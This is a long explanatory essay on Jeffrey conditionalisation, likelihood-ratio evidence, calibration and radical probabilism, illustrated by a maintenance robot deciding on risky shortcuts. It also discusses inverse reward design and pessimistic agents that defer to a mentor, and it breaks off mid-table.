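Order dependence is not necessarily a fault, because a weight is the agent's credence after an experience, and so reflects what the agent thought before as well as what it has just seen. A reading that moves the agent's credence in an empty tank from 0.5 to 0.7 is evidence that the tank is empty, while one that moves it from 0.9 to 0.7 is evidence that it isn't. The same weights in a different order therefore describe different evidence, and the final credences need not match. If two readings have the same evidential force whichever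 comes first, it would be a mistake to use the same weights in both orders.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

An agent can avoid this mistake by describing how strongly a reading supports an empty tank, instead of how confident the reading leaves it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading if the tank is empty divided by its probability if the tank is full. The agent multiplies its old odds by this number:

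new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Starting from even odds, a ratio of 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, which is a credence of 0.9. A ratio of 7/3 gives a credence of 0.7. Each reading on its own therefore has the same effect as before. Together, they give odds of

1 × 9 × 7/3 = 21,

or 21 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.955. The order makes no difference, because 9 × 7/3 equals 7/3 × 9.

| Readings | Credence using input weights | Credence using likelihood ratios |
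|---|---|---|
| Stronger, then weaker | 0.7 | about 0.955 |
| Weaker, then stronger | 0.9 | about 0.955 |

Two readings that both support an empty tank should normally make the robot more confident than either does alone, and only the last column shows this. If rigidity holds, the robot can then use 0.955 as an input weight to update its other credences, which raises its credence in a broken pump to about 0.77.

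The computer scientist Judea Pearl called evidence in this form virtual evidence. His method adds an imaginary observation to the agent's model, gives it the right likelihood ratio, and conditionalises on it as usual. The agent becomes certain only of the imaginary observation, and that certainty is as harmless as being certain of a gauge reading.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the readings are independent once we know whether the tank is empty. Two glances at a stuck gauge violate this assumption. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) also traces the difference between Jeffrey's and Pearl's approaches to whether one assumes independence.

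### Which form of input is right?

The same words can describe either kind of input. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of people. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The probability of disease is about 15% after a positive test and about 0.1% after a negative one. Suppose you see the result in the dark and are 80% sure that it is positive.

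Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of disease of 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%. Pearl's method gives about 3%. The answers differ because positive results are rare, with a probability of only about 6% before you looked. If you can tell positive from negative results in the dark 80% of the time, your glimpse has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability of a positive result to about 20%. To be 80% sure the result was positive after allowing for how rare positive results are, you would need a glimpse with a ratio of about 64.

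| What "80% sure" means | Probability that the test is positive | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Your opinion after considering everything, including how rare positive results are | 80% | about 12% |
| How often you read results correctly in the dark | about 20% | about 3% |

For Goldszmidt and Pearl, the choice is between a report made with "all things considered" and one made with "nothing else considered". In their example, you believe that Bill will stay away from a party if Mary goes. Mary is very well dressed, so you expect her to go and Bill to stay at home. Then someone tells you he has a strong hunch that Bill is going. If he hasn't seen Mary's dress, you should weigh his hunch against your own evidence. In their example the two cancel out, leaving you with no firm opinion about either guest. But if he has considered everything you know, you should adopt his conclusion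 that Bill is going, and infer that Mary is not.

For an instrument with a known error rate, the likelihood ratio is usually the right input, because the error rate describes the instrument and not the agent's prior beliefs. Input weights are appropriate when the number is already the credence the agent should end up with. Jacobs mentions a system of artificial agents in which each is supposed to replace its own credence about a shared question with that of the agent reporting to it. Such an agent should use Jeffrey's rule. Suppose it already had a credence of 0.9 that a tank was empty, and a colleague also reported a credence of 0.9. If it treated that report as a likelihood ratio of 9, its odds would rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and this increase would have no basis if both agents had relied on the same gauge.

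The opposite confusion is just as harmful. Suppose the display is blank, and a blank display is equally likely whether the tank is empty or full. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the robot's credence should stay at 0.9. But if the robot's software reports the blank display as a weight of 0.5 for each alternative, Jeffrey's rule changes the credence to 0.5, and the robot loses all its earlier information about whether the tank is empty or full.

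Jacobs suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting one's view of a situation and Pearl's method for improving it, but admits that this remains vague. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) suggests using Pearl's method for a couple of tests on one person, and Jeffrey's rule for finding a probability for a population, which requires many tests. If 800 of 1,000 people test positive, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are the proportions of positive and negative results, and about 12% of the group should have the disease. That calculation still needs rigidity, but that many positive results might reasonably make you suspect an outbreak or a faulty batch of tests, and either would change the probability of disease given a positive result. The paper does not claim to have settled when to use each rule.

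### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey's rule is part of a broader view that he called radical probabilism. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain, because probabilities must ultimately rest on evidence beyond doubt. Jeffrey rejected this and said that it is "probabilities all the way down". According to a review of his book *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this outlook was his philosophical reason for generalising conditionalisation.

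As *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains, radical probabilism denies that only learning something for certain can justify a change of belief. It also denies that there is an ideal, unbiased set of credences from which everyone should start. It does not claim that Jeffrey's rule is always correct, since Jeffrey did not think rigidity always holds. The rule does not impose regularity either, because an input weight can be 1.

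Radical probabilism does not even require exact credences. Jeffrey represents a person's opinions by a set of probability functions, which may disagree about propositions on which the person has no precise view. The robot's weight for an empty tank might be no more precise than a range from 0.85 to 0.95. Applying the rule to each value in that range gives credences in a broken pump from 0.695 to 0.765.

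Jeffrey still called himself a Bayesian, because he thought that people should maximise expected utility, the rule of choice behind the prodigality problem.

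## Does Jeffrey conditionalisation solve the problem?

Jeffrey conditionalisation solves one part of the prodigality problem. An agent that starts with some doubt about a proposition can keep learning by Jeffrey's rule without losing all of that doubt, so there is always some loss it would refuse to risk. But the doubt may be far too small to stop a bad bet, and the rule does nothing to make it larger.

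### What the rule achieves

Suppose an agent is unsure of K, and an experience leads it to give every alternative a weight above 0. Its new credence that K is false is

w₁ × P_old(not-K given A₁) + w₂ × P_old(not-K given A₂) + …

The agent had some doubt about K, so at least one of these conditional credences is above 0. Its weight is also above 0, so some doubt remains. The same argument applies to every later update.

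An agent with doubt d about a proposition will bet on it to gain g only if the possible loss is less than g(1 − d)/d. If the maintenance robot assigns probability 0.9 to the tank being empty, it will risk less than 9 to gain 1, and at 0.999 it will risk less than 999. An agent that learns only by Jeffrey conditionalisation can also satisfy regularity throughout its life.

The guarantee is weaker than it may seem. As long as the robot has some doubt, there is a limit on the loss it will risk, but that limit grows without bound as the doubt shrinks towards 0. If its weight for an empty tank rises from 0.999 to 0.999999, the most it will risk losing to gain 1 rises from 999 to 999,999.

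Jeffrey's rule also does not remove any certainty that the agent did not acquire by learning. The laws of probability still give every logical truth a credence of 1, so the agent still takes Williamson's carrot bet. And if the robot started with credence 0 that its gauge could stick, that credence stays at 0 whatever the weights, because every term in the sum for a stuck gauge is 0.

### Recovering from certainty

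The guarantee fails once an update gives any possibility a weight of 1. Suppose faulty software gives a weight of 1 to the tank being empty. The robot then has credence 0 that the tank is full, so its credences conditional on a full tank are undefined, and Jeffrey's rule cannot give that possibility any weight again.

One repair is to treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by division, and Konek's *The Art of Learning* sets out laws for such credences. The robot could then keep its credence of 0.1 in a broken pump given a full tank, even with credence 0 in a full tank. If a full tank later received a weight of 0.001, the robot's credence in a broken pump would be 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.7993. But the robot still can't learn that weight from its gauges. If it conditionalises on anything it thought had some chance of happening, such as three other gauges reading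 "full", it stays certain that the tank is empty.

Other theories let an agent give up a certainty directly. Isaac Levi's theory of belief change includes a step called contraction, in which an agent stops fully believing something. Greco appeals to contraction to explain how remembering that a party is a surprise can undo certainty about when it starts. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum has a framework for agents that lose certainties, for example by forgetting. In the simplest case, where E is the only certainty lost, it requires that

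P_new(X given E) = P_old(X).

This condition kept Huey's opinions about the faces of the die in the same proportion to one another once he took seriously the possibility that it would land on its edge. The condition alone does not determine how much credence E should keep.

An agent can recover from certainty by going back to the credences it had before it became certain. The robot began with a credence of 0.5 that the tank was empty. If it stored that number and the gauge's reading, it can update again using the gauge's real error rate and reach 0.999. Three contrary readings then lower its credence to about one in a million, as they should. A robot that stores only its latest credences can't do this, so it can never correct the mistake of assigning a weight of 1.

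### Where do the weights come from?

Jeffrey's rule works with whatever weights the agent supplies. The robot's gauge is right 99.9% of the time, so a reading of "empty" should take its credence in an empty tank from 0.5 to 0.999. Suppose the robot uses a weight of 0.99999 instead. It then values the shortcut at

0.99999 × 1 − 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.89999,

or about +0.90, and takes it. At the gauge's real error rate, the shortcut is worth about −9.0. The table shows how the mistake plays out for different losses, with a gain of 1 in each case.

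| Loss if the tank is full | Value to a robot with a weight of 1 | Value to a robot with a weight of 0.99999 | Value at the real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +1 | about +1.0 | about +0.5 |
| 10,000 | +1 | about +0.90 | about −9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | +1 | about −9.0 | about −999 |

The robot with a little doubt avoids the worst bet, but for any loss between 999 and 99,999 it makes the same mistake as the robot with no doubt. It lacks calibration. An agent's weights are calibrated if the propositions it gives a weight of 0.9 are true nine times in ten, and likewise for every other weight.

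Lopsided bets depend on extreme weights, which are the hardest to calibrate. A gauge that is wrong once in a thousand readings has about a 37% chance of passing a thousand tests without an error. To be 95% confident that a gauge errs less than once in 100,000 readings, a tester would need about 300,000 tests in a row without an error. A designer who has run only 3,000 error-free tests can rule out only error rates much above one in a thousand. It would therefore be sensible to cap the robot's weight at 0.999, which is low enough that the robot refuses the shortcut.

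The philosopher David Christensen objected that Jeffrey's theory does not explain this part of learning. What a person should conclude from an experience depends on what she already believes, but Jeffrey's rule applies only after she has settled on her weights. Jeffrey did not mind, because he thought that medical training teaches a pathologist to turn what she sees under a microscope into sensible credences, and that a general theory of rationality has nothing to add.

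Konek thinks the theory can give more guidance. He proposes that an agent estimate, for each situation it considers possible, the chance of having the experience it just had. The agent then multiplies each estimate by its old credence in that situation and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the robot uses the gauge's error rate as the estimate, it gets a credence of 0.999.

This also gives a test for weights that come from elsewhere. Konek shows that an agent may use its weights as given only if its odds changed by the ratio of the evidence's likelihoods under the two hypotheses. A weight of 0.99999 moves the robot from even odds to 99,999 to 1, so the reading would have to be 99,999 times as likely with an empty tank as with a full one. It is only 999 times as likely, so the weight fails the test.

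In one of Konek's examples, Vanji takes an HIV test that is right 95% of the time, and her prior credence that she has HIV is 0.001. She looks at the result and feels certain that it is positive. But she is anxious, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that she would misread a negative result as positive. Since only about 5% of results are positive, this lowers her credence that the result is positive from 1 to about 0.84. When she was certain, she would have risked anything to win 1 on the result being positive, but now she would risk only about 5.

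Vanji has to estimate the 1%, because Konek's method does not produce it, and Konek agrees with Jeffrey that making such estimates well is a skill. But someone can measure an instrument's error rate, which is easier than checking whether a robot's final credences are right in thousands of different situations.

### Doubts about the source

An agent may also learn later that its source was unreliable. For example, a jelly bean looks red, and then you discover that the light in the room is red. Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism* that Jeffrey's rule cannot deal properly with such discoveries.

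The trouble comes from rigidity. Before you look at the bean, you treat its colour and the colour of the light as independent. Suppose you then look and update by Jeffrey's rule, with the alternatives "the bean is red" and "the bean is not red". Rigidity means that the update doesn't change your credence in a red light given either alternative, so the two colours remain independent. Learning that the light is red therefore cannot change your confidence that the bean is red, although it should make you much less confident.

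The maintenance robot can make a harmful version of this mistake. Suppose again that one gauge in a thousand is stuck at "empty" and that the robot starts with even odds about the tank. After the gauge reads "empty", its credence in an empty tank should be about 0.998. Suppose also that the shortcut now gains 1 if the tank is empty and loses only 100 if it isn't, so it is worth taking. Then a technician reports that the gauge is stuck.

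| Method | Credence in an empty tank after the reading | Credence after the technician's report | Value of the shortcut after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule with the alternatives "empty" and "full" | 0.998 | 0.998 | about +0.80 |
| Conditionalising in a model that includes stuck gauges | 0.998 | 0.5 | −49.5 |

A stuck gauge reads "empty" whatever is in the tank, so a report that the gauge is stuck should return the robot to even odds. A robot that used Jeffrey's rule over the two alternatives takes the shortcut anyway. It was never certain of anything, but it cannot undo its update on the gauge reading.

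A theorem by Grünwald and Halpern identifies the error. It compares Jeffrey's rule with conditionalising in a fuller model that includes how the observation came about. The two methods agree exactly when the observation is equally probable in every situation within the same alternative. They disagree here because, with a full tank, a working gauge reads "empty" once in a thousand times and a stuck one every time. The theorem also assumes that the weights are calibrated, and a robot can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Grünwald and Halpern show that if all the possible observations concern the same alternatives, some way of generating them always meets the theorem's condition, but a real gauge may not work that way.

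Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism*, replies to Weisberg that rigidity fails for the alternatives he uses, so nobody should apply the rule to them. With suitable alternatives, later discoveries have the right effect. For the robot, each alternative would specify both whether the tank is empty or full and whether the gauge is working or stuck. An empty tank with a working gauge would have a weight of about 0.997, and the other three combinations about 0.001 each. If the robot then learns that the gauge is stuck, the two remaining alternatives have equal weight, so its credence that the tank is empty returns to 0.5. This defence of the rule is correct, but as with the dim display, the weights already contain the answer that the robot needed.

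Miller makes the related point that conditionalisation is only part of how a Bayesian learns from perception, and that whatever turns an experience into an input need not preserve independence. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* holds that an agent that updates only particular propositions needs less rigidity than Weisberg assumes. That helps as long as the agent never needs the connection between the bean and the light.

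Konek's method takes the connection into account. In Konek's example, you have been reading for an hour, perhaps leaning on your elbow, when your arm starts to tingle and you suddenly feel 99% sure that you are having a heart attack. Beforehand, your credence in a heart attack was 0.001, and whether you were leaning was irrelevant to it. You have no idea whether you were leaning. Konek supposes that the chance of this experience is 0.99 if you are having a heart attack, 0.1 if you are well and were leaning, and 0.01 if you are well and were not leaning. Your credence in a heart attack should then be about 0.018. It should fall to about 0.01 if you learn that you were leaning, and rise to about 0.09 if you learn that you were not.

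Weisberg argues that the force of an experience should depend on background beliefs and that the order of the evidence should not matter, but that neither conditionalisation nor Jeffrey's rule can satisfy both demands. Attaching a fixed likelihood ratio to each experience makes the order irrelevant, but then seeing a red-looking bean has the same force under any light. In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow proposes a different updating rule for evidence whose force depends on the agent's theories, with conditionalisation as a special case. The robot needs only a likelihood ratio that depends on whether the gauge is stuck.

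### Growing confident in a falsehood

Agents can also go wrong by being too modest about their evidence. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, imagines a microbiologist, Freya, whose sample of bacteria is either strain A or strain B. A characteristic is present in 75% of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. Her sample is strain B, but she starts with even odds. She inspects 40 different parts, and each time the characteristic is present but she ends up only 70% sure that it is. After 40 updates by Jeffrey's rule, she is about 99% sure that the sample is strain A.

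Before her first inspection, Freya should expect to find the characteristic with a probability of

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875.

A weight of 0.7 is lower than this, and lower even than the 0.75 she would expect if she were sure of strain A, so each inspection makes her less confident that the characteristic is present in that part. Only strain A can lack it, so her credence in strain A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after one inspection and to 0.67 after two. Even if her credence in strain B starts at 0.99, two inspections bring it down to 0.53.

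Freya never becomes certain of the false strain, but her credence in it gets arbitrarily close to 1. By the 173rd inspection, her credence in the true strain is below one in a million, and she would stake about a million on the false strain to win 1. Enough inspections of this kind will lead her to risk any given finite loss.

Trpin argues that Freya's evidence isn't misleading, because she always thinks the truth about each part more likely than the alternative. Jeffrey's rule goes wrong, on Trpin's account, because it makes her theories fit her degree of confidence instead of the bacteria. The usual defence of the rule, when rigidity holds, is a Dutch book argument like the one for conditionalisation, but Freya ends up nearly certain of a falsehood even though she is safe from a Dutch book.

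The better diagnosis is that Freya has used the wrong kind of input. If 0.7 is her opinion after considering everything, the first inspection lowers her odds on the characteristic from 7:1 to 7:3, so it counts as evidence against the characteristic by a factor of three. Later inspections also count against it, but less each time, because she expects the characteristic less as her credence in strain A rises. If she means only that the instrument is right 70% of the time, a positive reading has a probability of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 for strain A and 0.7 for strain B. Each positive reading then favours strain B by a factor of 7/6, and 40 of them favour it by about 476 to 1. Her credence in strain B, the true strain, would be about 0.998.

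Her weights are also badly calibrated. If the characteristic were present only 70% of the time when she was 70% sure, about 12 of the 40 parts would lack it, and strain A would be the right conclusion. But all 40 have it, so she is underconfident about each part, which makes her overconfident about the strain. A designer who lowers every weight as a precaution may therefore produce an agent that takes lopsided bets on a false theory.

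Trpin considers letting agents skip an update when an unclear observation would overturn a strong belief, but he points out that this would also protect strong beliefs that are false. He adds that the problem usually appears only over a long series of observations. A designer who tests one update at a time is therefore unlikely to find it.

### Conditionalising in a richer model

Most of these difficulties disappear if the agent conditionalises on the reading itself, in a model that includes the gauge and its faults as well as the tank. The agent becomes certain of what the gauge reads but remains uncertain about everything else. The gauge's error rate determines how far the agent's credences move, and a later report that the gauge is stuck undoes the effect of the reading.

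In principle, conditionalising in a larger model can replace Jeffrey's rule. Konek reports a theorem by Diaconis and Zabell that a change of credences could have come from such conditionalising exactly when there is some finite number B such that no proposition's new credence is more than B times its old one. With finitely many possibilities, all of which start with a credence above 0, such a number always exists, so every Jeffrey update in that setting is equivalent to learning some further proposition for certain.

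Accuracy is another reason to behave as if one had the larger model. Konek proves that if an agent's credences over time do not fit his method, some other series of credences has higher expected accuracy under every possible assignment of objective chances. His proof covers finite models and agents that start with a credence above 0 in every possibility. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) find in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* that, unless one assumes rigidity, Jeffrey's rule violates the norm that an agent should make its credences as accurate as it can.

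The richer model also handles repetition better. Suppose you glimpse a coin nine times in the same poor light and it looks the same each time. If you count each glimpse as favouring heads by 4 to 1, your odds reach about 262,000 to 1. Daniel Garber raised this objection against an earlier rule that used a fixed input for each experience. Konek answers that the chance of the second glimpse depends on the first. If the light and the coin have not changed, you were almost sure to have the same experience again, whichever way the coin landed, so the later glimpses add almost nothing and your odds stay near 4 to 1.

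The robot is still certain of the reading, so it would stake anything on having received "empty". This rarely matters, because losses usually depend on the tank rather than the reading. When they do depend on the reading, for instance if the owner pays a large fine for a false entry in the safety log, the designer can allow for the chance that the robot's memory is faulty.

Sometimes the agent has no richer model to use. For example, you cannot describe what made a voice on a recording sound like Gielgud's. Grünwald and Halpern add that people often see what the larger model should contain only after the information arrives. Judy Benjamin could not have listed in advance everything that headquarters might say over the radio, let alone assigned each message a probability. In such cases, Jeffrey's rule lets the agent use a considered judgement that it cannot break down further. The rule is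 properly a substitute for the model the agent lacks, and its results are only as good as that judgement.

### Can a limited agent keep its doubts?

Larger models take more computation and memory to use. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a computer that keeps track of which of 100 people have a disease. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to list, and the computer may not even be able to store all the information it has received.

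Greco uses this to argue against never being certain. Someone who wanted credences that already allowed for every doubt that high stakes might raise could hardly ever conditionalise. She would have to update by a rule that eliminates no possibilities, and apply it to far more possibilities than she could think about. Greco asks how people could update credences over all of them if they need outright beliefs because they cannot plan with so many possibilities in mind.

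This is a strong argument against keeping a separate credence for every possible mistake, but an agent can group mistakes together. The robot needs only one credence for all the ways its gauge might read "empty" whatever is in the tank, whether from rust, a loose wire or a cause nobody has thought of. If that credence is one in a thousand, the robot will not risk much more than 1,000 to gain 1, however often it reads the gauge.

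If the robot has several gauges and treats their faults as independent, its doubt soon becomes negligible as they agree. It can avoid this by also assigning a probability to a fault that would make all of them read "empty" together. If that probability is one in 10,000, the robot's doubt stays near that level even after a hundred gauges agree. Someone still has to choose these probabilities, and records of past failures are a better basis for them than whatever comes to mind when a bet is offered, which is when Greco's believer has to decide how much to doubt.

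Konek has another answer to the worry that a demanding rule takes too much calculation. An agent can behave as if it were following the rule without doing the calculations. For example, someone can catch a ball as if she had predicted its path, just by running so that it keeps moving at a constant speed across her field of view. Similar shortcuts might keep an agent's credences close to what a richer model would recommend. Konek admits that such shortcuts may not exist, and one that works for everyday readings may fail for the rare faults that make a lopsided bet dangerous.

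Greco is still right that a limited agent must take a great deal for granted. The robot can keep its doubts about the tank and treat the colour of the paint on the pipes as settled, since little depends on it. This stops working if somebody starts using the paint to mark which pipes carry acid, because a mistake about the colour could then be dangerous.

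## Which forms of soft updating work in learned agents?

Soft updating means learning from evidence without becoming certain of it, as Jeffrey's rule allows. Some proposed designs for artificial agents keep the agent unsure of what its sensors have detected, and others keep it unsure of what its designers want or how the world works. No experiment on these designs appears to train an agent to update by Jeffrey's rule and then test whether it refuses a small gain as the possible loss grows. Jeffrey's rule has uses in probabilistic programming, such as estimating how many people in a group have a disease, but those programs do not place bets.

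We can still work out what each design would do with a lopsided bet. To refuse ruinous bets, an agent needs a source of doubt and a decision rule that takes that doubt into account.

### Certainty about a signal and nothing else

Jeffrey's rule takes its weights as given, so they have to come from outside the rule. In *Imaginary Foundations*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) approaches this problem by asking how to build a robot that searches for mushrooms. Its eye is a grid of light sensors, and many different scenes can produce the same signal. A small cube nearby can look the same as a larger cube further away, and a red cube under white light can look the same as a white cube under red light.

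Schwarz gives the robot an observation model and has it conditionalise on the signal it receives, because giving each signal a fixed set of weights would wipe out the robot's earlier evidence, as the blank display did.

This seems to require a mushroom-hunting robot to have credences about electrical events in its own wiring. Schwarz avoids this by adding labels to the robot's model, one for each signal. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching label, which could be as simple as "A" or "B". He calls the labels imaginary propositions, by analogy with imaginary numbers, because they need not describe anything. The robot then changes its credences about the world as Jeffrey's rule would, with weights that come from its earlier credences about which labels go with which scenes.

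Suppose the robot thinks a tablecloth is equally likely to be red, green or blue. It gives label A a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. After receiving A, its credence is 1/2 in green and 1/4 each in red and blue. If it looks again from the same place, it expects A whatever the colour, so the second look changes almost nothing.

The labels could also remove the maintenance robot's remaining certainty that its gauge read "empty". In Schwarz's model, the robot can doubt what the gauge read, because that is a fact about the world. It is certain only of a label, which describes nothing, so nobody can settle a bet on it. Schwarz considers treating each label as a claim that its signal arrived, which would make such a bet possible again, but argues that the model does not need this.

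The model still depends on the credences the robot starts with. Schwarz describes a robot that expects A now if the cloth is red and A a moment later if it is blue. It becomes confident of red after its first look and of blue after its second. Likewise, a robot that gives no credence to stuck gauges would go on trusting a stuck gauge. Schwarz points out elsewhere that Isaacs and Russell (2023) offer other models for imperfect sensors and prove that their updates maximise expected accuracy, which his own paper does not do.

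The full calculation is also too demanding for most real systems. Schwarz discusses a shortcut in which the sensory parts of the system produce a single best guess about the scene, and the rest of the system uses that guess as its input. He adds that acting directly on a single guess is much easier than calculating expected utilities. But doing so would bring back the prodigality problem, because the robot would ignore the possibility that its guess is wrong. The shortcut is safe for lopsided bets only if the robot treats the guess as a signal that might be wrong.

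### Does anything have to be certain?

A radical probabilist can object that labels only move the certainty further inside the machine. A camera's message passes through cables, memory and several programs, and any of them can corrupt it. An agent that is certain of the message at one stage is assuming that everything after that stage works.

An engineer can reply that every system has to turn its input into evidence somewhere, and that a clean boundary makes the system easier to design. Running the same calculation on several computers can catch faults inside the boundary. But the agent could also attach some doubt to each calculation and repeat it when the result matters. Suppose a bet wins 1 if the agent's arithmetic is right and loses 10,000,000 if it is wrong, and the agent puts the chance of an error at one in a million. The bet's expected value is about −9. If an independent second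 calculation agrees, the chance of an error falls to about one in a trillion and the expected value rises to almost +1.

The stronger argument is that conditionalisation changes an agent's credences only when it observes something, but people also change their minds by thinking about a problem for longer. Someone who checks the truth-table for Williamson's formula makes no new observation about the outside world, yet each check should make her more confident. An agent that can do this needs to start with a credence below 1 in some logical truths, which the ordinary laws of probability forbid. But it could then refuse the carrot bet, which an agent using Jeffrey's rule still accepts. Logical induction, a theory of such credences, replaces the usual ban on sure losses with a weaker requirement. Roughly, no trader whose strategy a computer can run quickly should be able to make unlimited profits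 from the agent while risking only a limited amount.

Radical probabilism also suits agents that lack a complete model of the world. The usual guarantees for conditionalisation assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, which is a strong assumption for a program that is itself part of the world it models. A conditionaliser can add a hypothesis that none of its other hypotheses is right. Suppose the maintenance robot gives this extra hypothesis a credence of one in a million, and treats either gauge reading as equally likely if the hypothesis is true. The gauge then alternates between "empty" and "full" for ten readings. Under the ordinary model, the gauge is right 99.9% of the time, so it would have to make five errors, which has a chance of about 10⁻¹⁵. Under the extra hypothesis, the sequence has a chance of about one in a thousand, so that hypothesis is now about a million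 times as probable as the ordinary model.

But this would not expose a stuck gauge. The robot would expect ten readings of "empty" from a good gauge on an empty tank, so those readings make the extra hypothesis even less probable.

Radical probabilism allows many more changes of credence than conditionalisation, but it does not determine which changes the agent should make. An agent can trust the results of a good process of observation and thought, but somebody has to decide which processes are good. If the agent trusts a bad one, its weights will be wrong and it may accept ruinous bets.

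### Treating a stated reward as evidence

An agent can also be unsure what its reward should be. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and writes a reward function that works well there. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and may drive straight into it if it follows her reward function literally.

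Inverse reward design treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she intended. For each reward function she might have intended, the robot calculates how well her stated function would have served it on the test maps. Let V be the intended reward that the stated function would earn there. The probability that she would write that function is then proportional to

exp(β × V),

where β represents how good she is at designing rewards. The robot combines this with its prior credences to get a credence in each possible intention. There was no lava on the test maps, so a function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignores it. Alice's silence about lava therefore tells the robot nothing. What she wrote about grass is informative, because a different preference there would have changed the robot's route.

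As in the off-switch game, this uncertainty makes no difference to a robot that averages the possible rewards. Suppose it thinks driving over a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and a route across one cell saves time worth 1. The average value of lava is 0, so the route has an expected value of +1 and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample several possible reward functions and choose the plan that does best under the worst of them. In the worst case, crossing the lava is worth 1 − 10 = −9, so the robot goes round.

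Planning for the worst case also requires a point of comparison, and the choice can change the decision. The maintenance robot's shortcut gains 1 if the tank is empty and loses 10,000 if it is full. If the robot measures everything against refusing, the worst result of the shortcut is −10,000, compared with 0 for refusing, so it refuses. If it measures everything against taking the shortcut, refusing is worth −1 if the tank is empty and +10,000 if it is full. The worst result of refusing is then −1, compared with 0 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem with uncertain rewards and tried several points of comparison. The average behaviour that the stated reward produced on the training maps worked best in their experiments.

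"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. In the simpler versions, the robot had sensors that could distinguish lava from other terrain. In one, two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The inverse reward design robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so it preferred targets on which both agreed. It entered lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that followed the stated reward literally.

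In a harder version, no sensor identified the terrain. The robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, and Alice fitted her reward to examples of dirt, grass and target cells. Inverse reward design still helped the robot avoid lava. Both robots did much worse when a program first sorted every cell into one of the three known types, because the program could label lava as a target. This sorting also discarded, before the robot planned its route, much of the information that might have shown the label was unreliable.

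Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot's caution would make it avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones, such as lava. They suggest that it ask the designer when the reward is unclear. The method also requires that the reward functions the robot considers include the intended one or something close to it. It assumes that designers' errors follow a simple pattern, although people may make the same mistake repeatedly.

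Sampling can also miss a rare danger. If one in a thousand of the plausible reward functions penalises lava, a robot that samples a hundred of them has about a 90% chance of missing every one that does. It would then cross the lava, however large the penalty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the related goal of choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled functions, but this also fails if none of them includes the penalty.

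### Learning from noisy rewards

Ordinary noise in a reward signal is easier to handle. Suppose each action earns a true reward of 0 or 1, and the signal reports the wrong one 20% of the time. If an action really earns 1 with probability r, its average signal is

0.2 + 0.6r.

A better action still has a higher average signal, so an agent that tries each action often enough can find the best one without being certain of any single reward. It can also detect some faults. The average signal should never be much above 0.8, and even if r is 1, the chance of twenty signals of 1 in a row is about 1%. If the agent had a hypothesis about broken sensors, it would therefore find a shower that always returned 1 suspicious.

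Averaging does not correct an error that is the same every time, as when a person always approves of the wrong thing. It also gives an agent no information about a loss it has never experienced. Suppose the maintenance robot takes the shortcut whenever its gauge reads "empty", and the tank is full on one such occasion in a thousand. After 500 shortcuts, there is about a 61% chance that it has never taken one with a full tank. In that case its average reward is +1, although the true expected value of the shortcut is −9.001. An agent that learns only from average rewards may have to suffer the loss before it starts avoiding the shortcut.

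### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can avoid a disaster it has never seen. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It lists the models from most to least probable, stopping when their combined probability exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under the listed model that is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the highest score.

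The proof that this makes the agent safe considers any event E that has never happened, such as opening a particular valve. It compares the true model with a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Nothing the agent has observed can favour either model, so if the second started with 1% of the true model's probability, its probability stays at 1% of the true model's. With β close enough to 1, the second model stays on the list, so the agent expects no reward from any plan that makes E happen.

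The agent can also ask a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, to choose its next action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent itself ever causing E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the second model's probability as a fraction of it. If both are 0.01 and β is 0.999999, the chance is at most 1%. The designers do not have to describe E to the agent. But the proof assumes that the true model is among the agent's models, and that the agent can represent models in which E leads to disaster.

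The fraction β acts like the probability thresholds that Buffon and others proposed. Suppose the maintenance robot has two models, one in which the tank is empty, with probability 0.999, and one in which it is full, with probability 0.001.

| Value of β | Models on the list | Shortcut that gains 1 or loses 10,000 | Shortcut that gains 1 or loses 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Empty tank only | Accepts | Accepts |
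| 0.9995 | Empty and full tank | Refuses | Refuses |

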